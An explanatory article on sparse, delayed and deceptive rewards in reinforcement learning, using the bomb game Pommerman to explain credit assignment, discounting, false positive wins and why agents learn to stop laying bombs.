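# Sparse, Delayed and Deceptive Rewards in Game-Playing Reinforcement Learning

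## What are sparse, delayed and deceptive rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and changes its behaviour so that actions followed by high rewards become more common. Games suit this method because their rules are fixed, a computer can easily play a great many of them, and each one ends in a clear result. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) starts with the method's best-known success, the March 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one.

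In many games, the only reward is the final result. This reward is sparse because almost every step earns nothing. It is delayed because the move that decided the game may have come hundreds of steps earlier. It can also be deceptive, as when an agent is rewarded for a win that came from its opponent's mistake. Pommerman, a bomb-laying game for computer agents, has all three problems, and *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) uses all three words to describe it.

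### The rules of Pommerman

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game modeled on the console game Bomberman as a benchmark, a shared test for comparing research groups' methods. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 by 11 board. Some squares hold unbreakable rigid walls, and others hold wooden walls, which explosions destroy. The layout changes randomly from game to game. A path always connects the agents, but wood blocks it at the start, so no agent can reach an opponent until one of them has used a bomb.

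At every step, all the agents simultaneously choose one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or lay a bomb. If an agent chooses an impossible action, such as walking into a wall, it stays put. Each agent begins with one bomb and gets it back after it explodes. A bomb explodes 10 steps after an agent lays it and sends flames along its row and column for two steps. The flames kill any agent they touch, including the one that laid the bomb, and set off other bombs in their path. Half the wooden walls hide power-ups, which give an agent an extra bomb, a longer blast or the ability to kick bombs across the board.

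A game lasts at most 800 steps. In the free-for-all version, the last agent alive wins. In the team version, the agents in opposite corners play as partners, and each sees only the squares around it. In both versions of the basic game, agents receive no reward until the end, when a winner gets +1 and a loser gets -1.

The Pommerman simulator scores a tie as -1, the same as a loss, so average reward can make an agent look weaker than it is. A game is tied when opponents are still alive at the last step or when the last agents die together. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 200 games between an opponent that never moved and a player that used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating sampled continuations of the game. The search player won 88 games, killed itself in 4 and tied 108. Its average reward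 was -0.12, even though it won far more games than it lost. If ties had scored zero, its average would have been +0.42.

Some experiments change the simulator's scoring. Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, scored a draw as 0. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, kept the -1 for a draw but added +1 for each dead enemy. Average rewards from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Scoring a draw as 0 also makes hiding better than dying even if the opponent survives, whereas with draws at -1, an agent that hides until step 800 gets the same final score as one that dies at step 20, unless the opponent destroys itself in the meantime.

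Experiments also differ in the size of the game. Kartal and colleagues found the full version too complex for their purposes, so they used two agents on a smaller board of 8 by 8 squares. Walls, wood, power-ups and starting corners still change at random, and the bombs and the 800-step limit stay the same. The game can unfold in fewer ways, because two agents with six actions each have 36 joint choices at every step, compared with 1,296 for four agents. It is also easier to tell what killed an agent. If the opponent dies in a two-agent game, either its own bomb or the learner's killed it. With four agents, a third agent may have killed it, and the learner can win a free-for-all because its rivals killed one another. Findings from the small game are good evidence about how the problem arises, but weaker evidence about how large it is in the full game.

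### Learning from one game

Suppose an agent plays a two-player game of Pommerman. The state is where the walls, agents, flames and bombs are at a given step, and how long each bomb has left before it explodes. An action is one of the six moves the agent can make. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In most work on Pommerman, the policy is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each move, such as 0.3 for "left" and 0.05 for "bomb". An episode is one complete game.

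The return at a given step is the sum of all rewards from there to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%. Plaat explains that the natural factor for chess and Go is 1, so that a win counts in full however distant it is. Pommerman researchers have chosen very different values. Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*, describe the factor as a half-life. At 0.9 a reward loses half its weight in about 7 steps, and at 0.99 in just under 70. They began training their agent at 0.5 and then raised the factor. They found that low factors favoured quick reactions, such as fleeing a blast, while high factors favoured longer tasks, such as fetching a power-up.

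In a game of up to 800 steps, the discount factor determines how much a distant win counts. Gao and colleagues trained with a factor of 0.9, which gives a win 100 steps away a weight of about 0.00003. Kartal and colleagues used 0.999, which leaves a win 800 steps away with 45% of its weight. Discounting shrinks distant punishments too. At 0.999, a -1 that arrives after 800 steps counts as only -0.45 at the start, so an agent can raise its return by delaying defeat, even where a tie scores no better than a loss.

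The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state if it keeps following its current policy. If the agent wins 60% of its games from a position and loses or ties the other 40%, the value is 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2, ignoring the discount. The advantage of an action is the expected return after that action minus the value of the state. If laying a bomb in this position would raise the win rate to 70%, the expected return after it is 0.4 and the advantage is 0.2. An action with a negative advantage has a lower expected return than the policy's average in that state.

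An agent has no direct access to these expectations. It plays, observes a return and compares the return with an estimate of the state's value, which serves as the baseline. The basic policy-gradient update then changes the network's weights, written θ, after each action:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, \hat{A}(s_t, a_t) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that action. The term with the triangle, the gradient, is the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable in that state. $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage, and the learning rate α is a small number that keeps each change modest. The update makes an action more likely if things went better than expected after it and less likely if they went worse, in proportion to how much better or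 worse they went.

If the agent wins from the position with value 0.2, the return is +1 and the estimated advantage is 0.8, so the update makes the chosen action more probable. If it loses, the estimated advantage is -1.2 and the update makes the action less probable. The same calculation applies to every other step of the game. Because the formula doesn't represent what caused the win, an action that prepared the decisive explosion and one that wasted time in a corner both become more probable, as long as the estimated values at the two steps were similar.

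Most algorithms make some updates before the final result is known. Kartal and colleagues used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which one output of the network, the actor, gives the policy and another, the critic, estimates the values of states. The algorithm adds up the rewards from the next few steps, adds the critic's discounted estimate for the state reached by then, and subtracts the critic's estimate for the starting state. When rewards are frequent, this gives quick feedback based on actual rewards. In Pommerman the rewards in the sum are nearly always zero, so for most of the game the algorithm only compares the critic's estimates with each other.

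### Three separate problems

A reward is sparse if it is zero at almost every step. For example, in a version of Battleship where the enemy has only one ship, occupying one square of a very large grid, nearly every shot earns nothing. When a shot does hit, the reward comes immediately and clearly results from that shot, so it is sparse but neither delayed nor deceptive. By contrast, *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) classes the Atari games Pong and Breakout among games with rewards everywhere, in which quick reactions are enough to score.

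A reward is delayed when it arrives long after the action that caused it. For example, a farming game might pay the player every turn for crops planted twenty turns earlier. The reward is not sparse, because money comes in every turn, and it is not deceptive, because good planting is rewarded. But the player must still connect each turn's income with the earlier decision that produced it. Working out how much each action contributed to a later result is called the credit assignment problem.

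Sparse and delayed rewards often occur together, and writers tend to combine them in one phrase. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two Atari games that Gao and colleagues cite as hard cases, require long sequences of correct actions before the first point. But the two kinds of reward cause different problems. An agent may never find a sparse reward, while it may receive plenty of delayed rewards and credit them to the wrong actions. Pommerman has two delays. A bomb takes 10 steps to have any effect, which the Borealis AI papers list separately as a "delayed action effect", and the agent receives the reward for that effect only when the game ends. If the bomb only clears some wood on the way to an opponent, the reward can come several hundred steps later.

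A reward can be deceptive without being sparse or delayed. RBC Borealis gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, in an account of its entry in the 2018 Pommerman competition. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but it found a spot on the course where it could score more points than by finishing, and it stayed there. The agent earned points often and promptly, but for behavior the designers didn't want.

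### Two meanings of "deceptive"

In the wider literature, a deceptive reward is one that draws learning away from the best policy. For example, a maze might offer a large reward at the exit and a small one for every step that reduces the agent's straight-line distance to it. If the straight line leads to a dead end and the true route starts by leading away from the exit, the small rewards draw the agent into the dead end. The agent has then reached a local optimum, a policy that no small change will improve, although a very different policy would do much better. Resnick and colleagues warned of this problem in Pommerman, where agents can learn never to lay a bomb because their own bombs so often kill them, even though they need bombs to destroy their opponents.

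The Borealis AI papers use "deceptive" more narrowly. In *Skynet*, Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) call the rewards deceptive because a win is quite often due to the opponent's "involuntary suicide", so an update based on that win reinforces actions that did not cause it. This narrow meaning concerns the cause of a single win, while the wider one concerns what the agent ends up learning over many games. An agent can have either problem without the other. It can win a few games by luck and still become a strong player, or it can get stuck in a policy of not placing bombs against an opponent that never makes a mistake.

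Others describe the same unearned wins in different terms. *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (2020) lists "noisy rewards caused by suicides" among the game's difficulties, RBC Borealis also calls them noise, and Huynh and colleagues call them false-positive rewards. Noise averages out over enough games, but a deceptive reward keeps pushing the agent towards the same behaviour. Which term fits depends on whether the agent's behaviour changes how likely its opponent is to fail. If the opponent blows itself up equally often whatever the agent does, the extra wins are noise. If it does so more often when the agent keeps its distance and lets the game run on, the reward is deceptive because it favours waiting.

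### False positive wins and false negative losses

Kartal and colleagues, in the paper on terminal prediction, borrow two terms from testing. A medical test gives a false positive when it reports a disease that the patient does not have. If the final reward is a test of fighting skill, a false positive win is a reward of +1 that the agent receives because the opponent destroyed itself. A false negative loss is a reward of -1 that follows from the agent's own self-destruction, as opposed to death by an enemy bomb. In the two-player game, with the simulator's scoring, the possible endings are these:

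| How the game ends | Reward | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's bomb kills the opponent | +1 | Earned win |
| The opponent's own bomb kills it | +1 | False positive win |
| The opponent's bomb kills the agent | -1 | Ordinary loss |
| The agent's own bomb kills it | -1 | False negative loss |
| Both die at once, or both survive 800 steps | -1 | Tie |

Five different endings produce only two different numbers, and the numbers are all that the learning method receives.

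An agent may do nothing useful in a false positive win, but it makes a real mistake in a false negative loss, and it deserves a penalty for standing beside a live bomb. The loss is "false" only because the same penalty also falls on laying the bomb, which the agent must do to earn a win. Kartal and colleagues consider these losses a major bottleneck. They say false positive wins can reward passive play, or "camping", in which an agent stays safe and waits for the opponent to fail. Training against an opponent that never moves or lays a bomb removes false positive wins, because that opponent cannot destroy itself, but the learner can still die from its own bombs.

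Some endings are hard to classify using the table. An agent with the right power-up can kick an opponent's bomb back at it, which takes skill even though the bomb was the victim's own. An agent can also block an opponent's escape from a bomb that the opponent has just laid. Kartal and colleagues exclude from false positives any win that is due to the agent's combat skill, so a program that labels games only by who laid the bomb will mislabel some of them. Gao and colleagues note in the *Skynet* paper that in the team version, an agent with a limited view generally cannot tell who laid the bomb that went off.

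## Why is it hard to learn from a result that comes only at the end?

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, asked how a program that has won a game of chess or checkers should divide the credit among the many decisions it made. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to this question. Minsky imagined a task of a million decisions and considered giving each a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work only if the decisions were largely independent, and that a machine built this way would be weak at solving problems. He also quoted Allen Newell, another early researcher, who thought it "extremely doubtful" that "win, lose or draw" held enough information for a program to learn from in any practical amount of time.

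Minsky's example of failure was Friedberg's machine for writing computer programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and reinforced the individual instructions whenever the whole program worked. The machine solved a few very simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction, like many moves in a game, is useful only in combination with others. In Pommerman, for example, laying a bomb is a good move if the agent then walks away from it.

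The plain policy gradient credits every move with the whole result, minus the baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as -1, the update makes everything Alice did more likely, including her mistakes. The usual baseline doesn't help, because Alice couldn't know in advance how good Megan was. She expected to win half the time, so the baseline is 0 and every move gets an advantage of +1.

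Alice can still learn this way. Over many games with many teammates, her mistakes will lead to more losses than her good moves do, so the updates will eventually favour the good moves. But she will have to play many games unless she has a method for separating skill from luck.

### How the noise grows with the length of the game

A simplified game shows how much harder this can make learning. An agent makes T moves, choosing at random between two options on each. Only one move affects the result. The right option on that move wins the game (+1), and the wrong one loses it (-1). The agent wins half its games on average, so the baseline is 0.

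At the decisive move, the update always points the right way. If the agent chose correctly, it won, and the update makes that choice more likely. If it chose wrongly, it lost, and the update makes the wrong choice less likely. Count this as a push of +1 in every game. At every other move, the choice had nothing to do with the result, so the push is +1 or -1 at random. The same network weights produce all the moves, so the pushes add up:

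$$\hat{g} = 1 + \sum_{t \neq k} \varepsilon_t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat{g}) = T - 1$$

Here $k$ is the decisive move and each $\varepsilon_t$ is a random push of +1 or -1. Averaging over N games leaves the signal at 1 and shrinks the typical size of the noise to $\sqrt{(T-1)/N}$. To reduce the noise to half the signal, the agent needs 4(T - 1) games. That is 28 games if each has 8 moves and 3,196 if each has 800, about 100 times as many. Each game is also 100 times as long, so the agent must play about 10,000 times as many moves in total.

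The calculation assumes that the other moves are independent of one another and of the result. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar argument for policy gradients in general. If the return depends only weakly on any single action, the variance of the update grows nearly linearly with the length of the episode, because the update is a sum of uncorrelated terms, one for each action. In most real games several moves affect the result and each adds to the signal, so the factor of 100 is an extreme case.

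*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that carry out long tasks. It points out that failed and unproductive actions can make an episode much longer than the shortest route to success. Those actions also add noise to the update. If a Pommerman agent wanders for 700 steps before a 100-step fight, its update includes the noise from all 800 moves.

One standard improvement removes the rewards that an agent received before an action, since the action can't have caused them. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that, with discounting, this makes the variance independent of the episode's length. But if the only reward comes at the end, there are no earlier rewards to remove, so the improved formula is identical to the original.

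Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of horizon length in a controlled experiment. Their agent had to label handwritten digits and received a reward immediately after each correct label. The researchers made the problem artificially harder by having the algorithm also credit each reward to earlier actions, over a horizon of 1 to 256 steps. The digits came in random order, so the earlier actions had no effect on the reward, and crediting them added only noise.

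Their theory predicts that the agent needs a constant number of examples because of the difficulty of the task itself, plus a number proportional to the horizon because of the poor credit assignment. The number of examples the agent needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks.

The estimate of 100 times as many games holds only if the constant is small. Suppose that learning to recognise walls, bombs and flames takes as many games as overcoming the noise from 100 moves. Going from 8 moves to 800 then raises the total from 108 units to 900, or about 8 times as many games. Hilton and colleagues also note that their steps were independent and that their agent never had to search for a reward. They say it is unclear whether the constant is small enough to ignore in any realistic task.

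### What discounting removes

A discount factor below 1 reduces the noise by shrinking the updates for moves far from the end, but it also shrinks the reward for any early move that mattered. The table shows the weight of a final reward at three distances, for discount factors that Pommerman researchers have used or considered.

| Discount factor | 10 steps before the end | 100 steps | 800 steps |
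|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Whether discounting helps depends on when the decisive move comes. In the simplified 800-move game, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the contribution of early moves so much that the total noise is only that of about 50 undiscounted moves. If the decisive move comes 10 steps before the end, the agent needs about 240 games instead of 3,196. If it comes 400 steps before the end, its push also shrinks to less than 2% of its full size, and the agent needs more than 600,000 games.

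Salimans and colleagues make the same point about Atari games. Discounting was critical to success there because most actions have short-lived effects, but it biases the update when actions have lasting effects. In Pommerman, fleeing a blast has a short-lived effect and clearing a path through the wood has a lasting one.

### Full returns and temporal differences

So far the agent has waited for the result and applied it to every move. Temporal-difference learning instead adjusts each estimate of a state's value towards the estimate for the next state. The size of the adjustment depends on the temporal-difference error:

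$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V$ is the estimated value of a state, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and γ is the discount factor. If the agent receives no reward but moves from a state it valued at 0.2 to one it values at 0.5, the temporal-difference error is 0.3 (ignoring the discount). The agent then raises its estimate for the earlier state, and an actor-critic method such as A3C also makes that move more likely.

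Updating each state's estimate from the next reward and the next state's estimate passes value backwards slowly. Suppose an agent always goes through the same 800 states and wins, and all its estimates start at 0. In the first game, only the last state's estimate rises, because only that state is followed by a reward. In the second game, the estimate for the state before it also rises, and the value reaches the first state after 800 wins. If the algorithm adds up the rewards from 20 steps before it uses an estimate, the value moves back 20 states per game and reaches the first state after 40 wins. Learning from full returns changes all 800 estimates after a single win.

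Temporal differences let an agent reuse what it already knows about later states. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schökopf, 2024) gives a small example. States 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. An agent that picks between these actions at random should value all three states at 0.5. If the agent has started from state 1 a hundred times but from state 2 only once, learning from full returns leads it to value state 2 at 0 or 1, depending on how that one game ended. With temporal differences, it can use its good estimate for state 3 and value state 2 at about 0.5. Similarly, once a Pommerman agent has learned from many games that a trapped opponent usually dies, it can credit a new way of trapping opponents without waiting for the game to end.

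Accurate values would also solve the problem of noise in the simplified game. The expected result stays at 0 until the decisive move, then changes to +1 or -1 and stays there. The temporal-difference error is therefore zero at the other 799 moves, so the algorithm updates only the decisive move.

Accurate values are hard to learn. A full return is an unbiased sample of a state's value, but it varies a lot from game to game. A temporal-difference target varies less, but it is biased whenever the estimate for the next state is wrong. If the network wrongly rates a trapped opponent as an even position, the move that sets the trap gets no credit until that estimate improves. Pan and Schökopf describe the usual compromise of adding up the actual rewards over more steps before using an estimate, as A3C does. This reduces the bias but increases the variance.

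Pignatelli and colleagues criticise this family of methods for treating an action's closeness in time to a reward as a sign that it caused the reward. In their example game, the agent must pick up a key that later opens a door to a reward. An agent that is still exploring may take hundreds of pointless steps between the key and the door. The steps just before the reward then get most of the credit, and picking up the key gets very little. Other methods try to spread the final reward over the moves that led to it.

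### Finding a reward and crediting it

All these calculations assume that the agent sometimes wins. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a test called "deep sea" in which it almost never does. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns, and drops one row at each step while moving left or right. It earns +1 only if it goes right every time. An agent that moves at random does so with probability $2^{-N}$, which is about once in 1,000 games with 10 rows and about once in a million billion with 50. Each move to the right also carries a small penalty, so the only frequent feedback teaches the agent to go left.

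Assigning credit is easy in this game because every move in a winning episode was necessary. The hard part is finding a winning episode at all. Osband and colleagues compared three algorithms on grids of 10 to 50 rows, and only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for efficient exploration, did well. One of the other two was A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm used in Pommerman.

The game with the key and the door involves both problems. The agent first has to stumble on the whole sequence, then work out that the key mattered. To tell which problem is holding an agent back, Pignatelli and colleagues suggest checking whether its experience already contains enough successes to learn from. If it does and the agent still doesn't improve, the problem is credit assignment. Nobody knows how many successes are enough. Several studies they cite found that common algorithms learned little from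 a few isolated successes, but did much better when researchers replayed those successes more often.

In Pommerman, counting wins is not a reliable way to apply this test. An agent may have thousands of false positive wins and no earned ones, in which case it has never found the behaviour it needs to learn.

### Why AlphaZero can learn from final results

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with no reward except the final result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that it started from random play and reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours. Newell's doubt about learning from "win, lose or draw" therefore doesn't hold in general. But AlphaZero doesn't use the result in the way a plain policy gradient does. It trains its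 network to minimise this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the network's predicted result $v$ with the actual result $z$, which is -1, 0 or +1. The second compares the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities that a tree search produced for the same position. The third keeps the weights small. The final result enters only the first term. If AlphaZero plays a bad move and wins anyway, the win raises the predicted result for the position but doesn't directly make the move more likely. The policy learns to imitate the search, which runs about 800 simulations before each move to compare many possible moves from the same position.

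Search therefore gives the policy a detailed training signal at every move instead of one number per game. It can also correct the network's errors near the end of a game, where simulations reach finished positions that the rules can score. There, the search can find a winning move even if the network's estimates are poor. The network learns from those positions, and its better estimates then help the search earlier in the game.

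AlphaZero also gets more information from each result because the latest version of its network plays both sides. Ignoring draws, each side wins about half the time, so a result carries about one bit of information, the maximum for a game with two outcomes. If one side won 95% of games, the average would be about 0.3 bits. An agent that nearly always wins or nearly always loses usually sees the same result whether its moves are good or bad. Self-play also ensures that the agent finds rewards in Go, where even games between random players end with a winner under the usual scoring.

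Learning the values still takes an enormous number of games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that AlphaZero learns its value estimates from "only one noisy binary result per entire game", and estimates that its main Go run would have taken one of Google's specialised chips about 41 years. Wu's own program, KataGo, used a quick, shallow search for most moves to finish more games and collect more results. It also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. If a player loses a game of Go because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of each point directly shows where the mistake was, which the network would otherwise have to infer from the result alone. In Wu's comparison runs, these extra predictions made learning noticeably more efficient, even after the program had become strong.

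Playing against an equal opponent helps less in Pommerman, where two copies of a cautious agent can hide from each other until the game ends in a tie and both receive -1.

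## Why do agents give up the action they need in order to win?

At the start of a Pommerman game, wood separates the agent from its opponents, so its first bombs can't hit any player but the agent itself. If it fails to escape one, it receives a false negative loss, and the resulting update makes it less likely to lay bombs. The agent needs several bombs to reach an opponent and another to kill it, so a beginner often loses this way many times before its first earned win.

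### How often a random player kills itself

Kartal and colleagues calculated the danger that an agent's own bomb poses to it if it moves at random, as an untrained network roughly does. The agent has just laid its only bomb and is standing on it. It makes nine moves before the explosion, and each time it is equally likely to go up, down, left or right, or stay put. That gives 5⁹, or 1,953,125, equally likely sequences of moves. If the agent walks into a wall it stays where it is, and once it has left the bomb's square it can't go back.

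Gao and colleagues explain how to count the sequences one step at a time. The number of ways to be on a square after $t$ moves is the sum of the ways to be, one move earlier, on each square from which an action leads there. Dividing by $5^t$ gives the probability. The bomb's own square has a simple formula, because the agent can be there only if it never left. If $w$ of the four neighbouring squares are impassable, then $w + 1$ of the five actions keep the agent in place:

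$$P(\text{still on the bomb after } t \text{ moves}) = \left(\frac{w+1}{5}\right)^t$$

With two neighbouring squares impassable, as in a typical starting corner, the probability that a random agent never steps off its bomb is (3/5)⁹, or about 1%. But the agent often dies anyway because it is still nearby when the bomb explodes. In one corner of the board that Kartal and colleagues analysed, the agent was on the bomb's square at the explosion with probability 0.01, and on the two squares beside it with probabilities 0.23 and 0.14. All three squares were in the flames, so the agent killed itself with probability 0.38. In the other three corners, the probabilities were 0.38, 0.39 and 0.46.

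If each bomb typically has a 0.4 probability of killing a random agent, the agent survives $b$ bombs with probability $0.6^b$, which is 0.36 for two bombs, 0.13 for four and 0.017 for eight. Gao and colleagues say that an agent quite commonly needs eight bombs to clear a path to its enemies. About 59 out of 60 random agents would die before clearing such a path, and the survivors would still have earned no reward.

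The risk depends a lot on the surroundings. The safest place to lay a bomb is the middle of an empty board, where Gao and colleagues put the probability of self-destruction at 0.16. Even at that rate, only a quarter of random agents would survive eight bombs. The worst case that both papers describe is a long corridor with wood on both sides. The agent lays a very powerful bomb at the closed end, and the only safe square is around a corner at the far end, exactly nine moves away. Only one of the 1,953,125 possible nine-move sequences gets it there in time. A random agent that laid such a bomb once per game would escape, on average, about once in two million games. Looking one step ahead wouldn't save it, because by the time a single move would take it into the flames, it is already too far from safety.

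The corridor is an extreme case, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Its bomb has a blast strength of 10, while agents start with a strength of 2 and gain one point per power-up, so the agent would first have to collect eight power-ups.

The figure of 0.4 also rests on several simplifications. It comes from one randomly drawn starting board. Everything except the agent stands still, so no opponent lays a bomb or blocks the way out. The calculation uses only the agent's position when the bomb explodes, although flames last for two steps and a wandering agent can walk into them. The formula for several bombs assumes the same risk each time, but in a real game, clearing wood opens escape routes and lowers the risk, while power-ups that lengthen the blast raise it. Most importantly, the agent never learns, so the calculation describes only the experience that an untrained agent starts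 from.

### How the agent learns to stop

An agent can avoid killing itself with its own bombs by learning to flee, which takes a series of correct moves that differ from one position to the next. It can also avoid it by no longer laying bombs, which means lowering the probability of one action in every position.

The policy-gradient update favours the second way. After a false negative loss, it makes every action in the game less likely, including laying the bomb and the moves that followed. Those later moves vary from game to game, and some were good attempts to escape, so the updates against them partly cancel out. But every false negative loss includes a bomb, so the updates against laying one add up. A low discount factor weakens this effect. At 0.9, laying the bomb receives only about 39% of the penalty given to the last move before the explosion, which fits the finding by Peng and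 colleagues that agents trained with low discount factors learn to flee.

As the agent lays fewer bombs, each one adds more to its chance of dying, so the pressure to stop laying them grows. An untrained agent tries to lay a bomb about every six steps, so it will almost certainly kill itself soon whatever it does now. If it is going to lay eight more bombs, adding a ninth raises its chance of dying only from 98.3% to 99.0%, whereas adding one when it would otherwise lay none raises the chance from zero to 40%.

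Becoming somewhat better at fleeing doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a draw scores 0, that a win takes eight bombs, and that an agent that survives all eight always wins. If it survives each bomb with probability $s$, its expected return, ignoring the discount, is

$$s^8 - (1 - s^8) = 2s^8 - 1$$

An agent that attacks gets a return of -0.97 if it has a 60% chance of surviving each bomb, and -0.66 if it has an 80% chance. An agent that hides until the game ends gets 0. Attacking becomes better than hiding only when the chance of surviving each bomb reaches about 92%. Until then, hiding is a local optimum, because adding one bomb to a passive policy makes it worse. To do better, the agent would have to lay many bombs, escape from them and hunt down the opponent all at once.

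The simulator's own scoring, which gives -1 for a draw, should remove this trap, because hiding then scores no better than dying and any chance of winning makes attacking worthwhile. But an agent that has never won gets -1 whatever it does, so it cannot learn from the results which actions are better. Discounting also brings the trap back, because it shrinks the late penalty for a draw more than the early penalty for dying. With a discount factor of 0.999, if deaths come at about step 100 and wins at about step 200, the agent must survive about 85% of its bombs for attacking to beat hiding.

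Once the agent has nearly stopped laying bombs, it stops collecting the experience that could change its policy. If it lays a bomb with probability 0.001 at each step, it will lay an average of 0.8 bombs in a full game. It will lay eight or more in only about two games in a million, and will probably die in those. The A3C algorithm adds a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour to stop a policy from settling too early. This bonus can keep the probability of laying a bomb above zero, but occasional single bombs mostly give the agent more examples of dying.

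### Agents that gave up their bombs

In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019) describe an agent that learned the skill and then lost it. They first trained a network on 50,000 recorded games to copy SimpleAgent, the rule-based player that comes with the simulator. The copy laid bombs but did not reliably avoid the explosions. In 1,000 team games against opponents that never moved, a team of copies lost 15.6% of the time, even though only its own bombs could kill it. A filter that blocked moves into an imminent explosion cut the loss rate to 0.9%.

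Meisheri and colleagues then trained the copy for another 100,000 games with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, without further help. The resulting agent, which they named "Cautious", stopped laying bombs altogether, even to break wood, so it never left its own quarter of the board. It died by accident less often than SimpleAgent but rarely won, and most of its wins came from opponents blowing themselves up or from its teammate's kills.

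A second agent started from the same copy and kept laying bombs. It trained against easier opponents at first, with a modified reward and occasional corrections to its moves. Meisheri and colleagues credit the easier opponents with preserving the skill, but the two agents also differed in their rewards and in whether their moves were corrected.

By one measure, the Cautious team's policy improved when it gave up bombs. In 1,000 games against a team of the copies it had started from, it won 14.9%, lost 1.1% and tied the rest. It could win without bombs because an agent that does nothing can beat one that bombs carelessly.

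In other experiments, the reason agents fail to win is not always clear. Gao and colleagues trained agents with PPO against opponents that never moved, and the agents did not win once in 400,000 games (5,000 rounds of 80). They may have stopped laying bombs or still been dying from them, since either would result in a success rate of zero. But when the researchers blocked moves that led to certain death, the same algorithm learned to win, which suggests that self-destruction was the main obstacle. The agents also received a reward of 0.01 for each piece of wood they destroyed. If a bomb carries a 40% risk of a -1 loss, it would have to destroy 40 pieces of wood to offset that risk.

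Agents can escape this trap. When Resnick and colleagues introduced the game, they warned of the trap but also reported that some agents had already overcome it and learned to kick their bombs at opponents. In the small two-player game, Kartal and colleagues' plain A3C agent learned to kill an opponent that never moved, but only after a very large number of games. Huynh and colleagues started training without a penalty for accidental self-destruction so that their agent would keep exploring with bombs.

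Peng and colleagues changed the available actions because they expected agents to stop laying bombs. At each step, their network either chose one of the board's 121 squares as a destination or laid a bomb, and a standard path-finding algorithm worked out the steps to the chosen square. An agent can then escape by repeatedly choosing the same safe square, instead of having to pick the right direction at every step. Their agent, Navocado, was the best learning agent in the 2018 competition, although it also had extra rewards and a long training programme.

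Programs that weren't trained by policy gradients can fail in similar ways. In *CATArena* (2025), language models wrote programs to play Pommerman, and almost all the programs were ineffective. Some wandered without laying a bomb, some laid one and failed to escape, and others stood still. The policy-gradient explanation doesn't apply here, but a bomb is still useful only to a player that can reliably get away from it.

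### The same pattern without an opponent

An agent can also give up a better strategy in a game with no opponent to fight. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, built a set of small arcade games whose rewards lead players away from the best strategy. They describe three kinds of trap:

- A greed trap offers a small reward now that makes a larger one unattainable later.
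- A smoothness trap hides a very good route among many bad ones, so a player that samples a few nearby routes gives up on the whole area.
- A generality trap rewards a rule many times and then punishes it, as when a food is good for the player until it has eaten too much.

Pommerman is closest to the smoothness trap, because the strategies that resemble good bombing mostly end in death, while hiding earns no early reward. The game DeceptiZelda is similar, with a short, safe route to one exit and a long route past deadly enemies to a much larger reward. Anderson and colleagues tested 36 programs that look ahead with a game simulator, running each 10 times per level. On DeceptiZelda's two levels, only 4 and 13 of the 360 runs per level met the standard for good play. The simulator gave the programs the rules, but they had too little time to examine every possible future, and the shortcuts they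 used to save time led them away from the better route.

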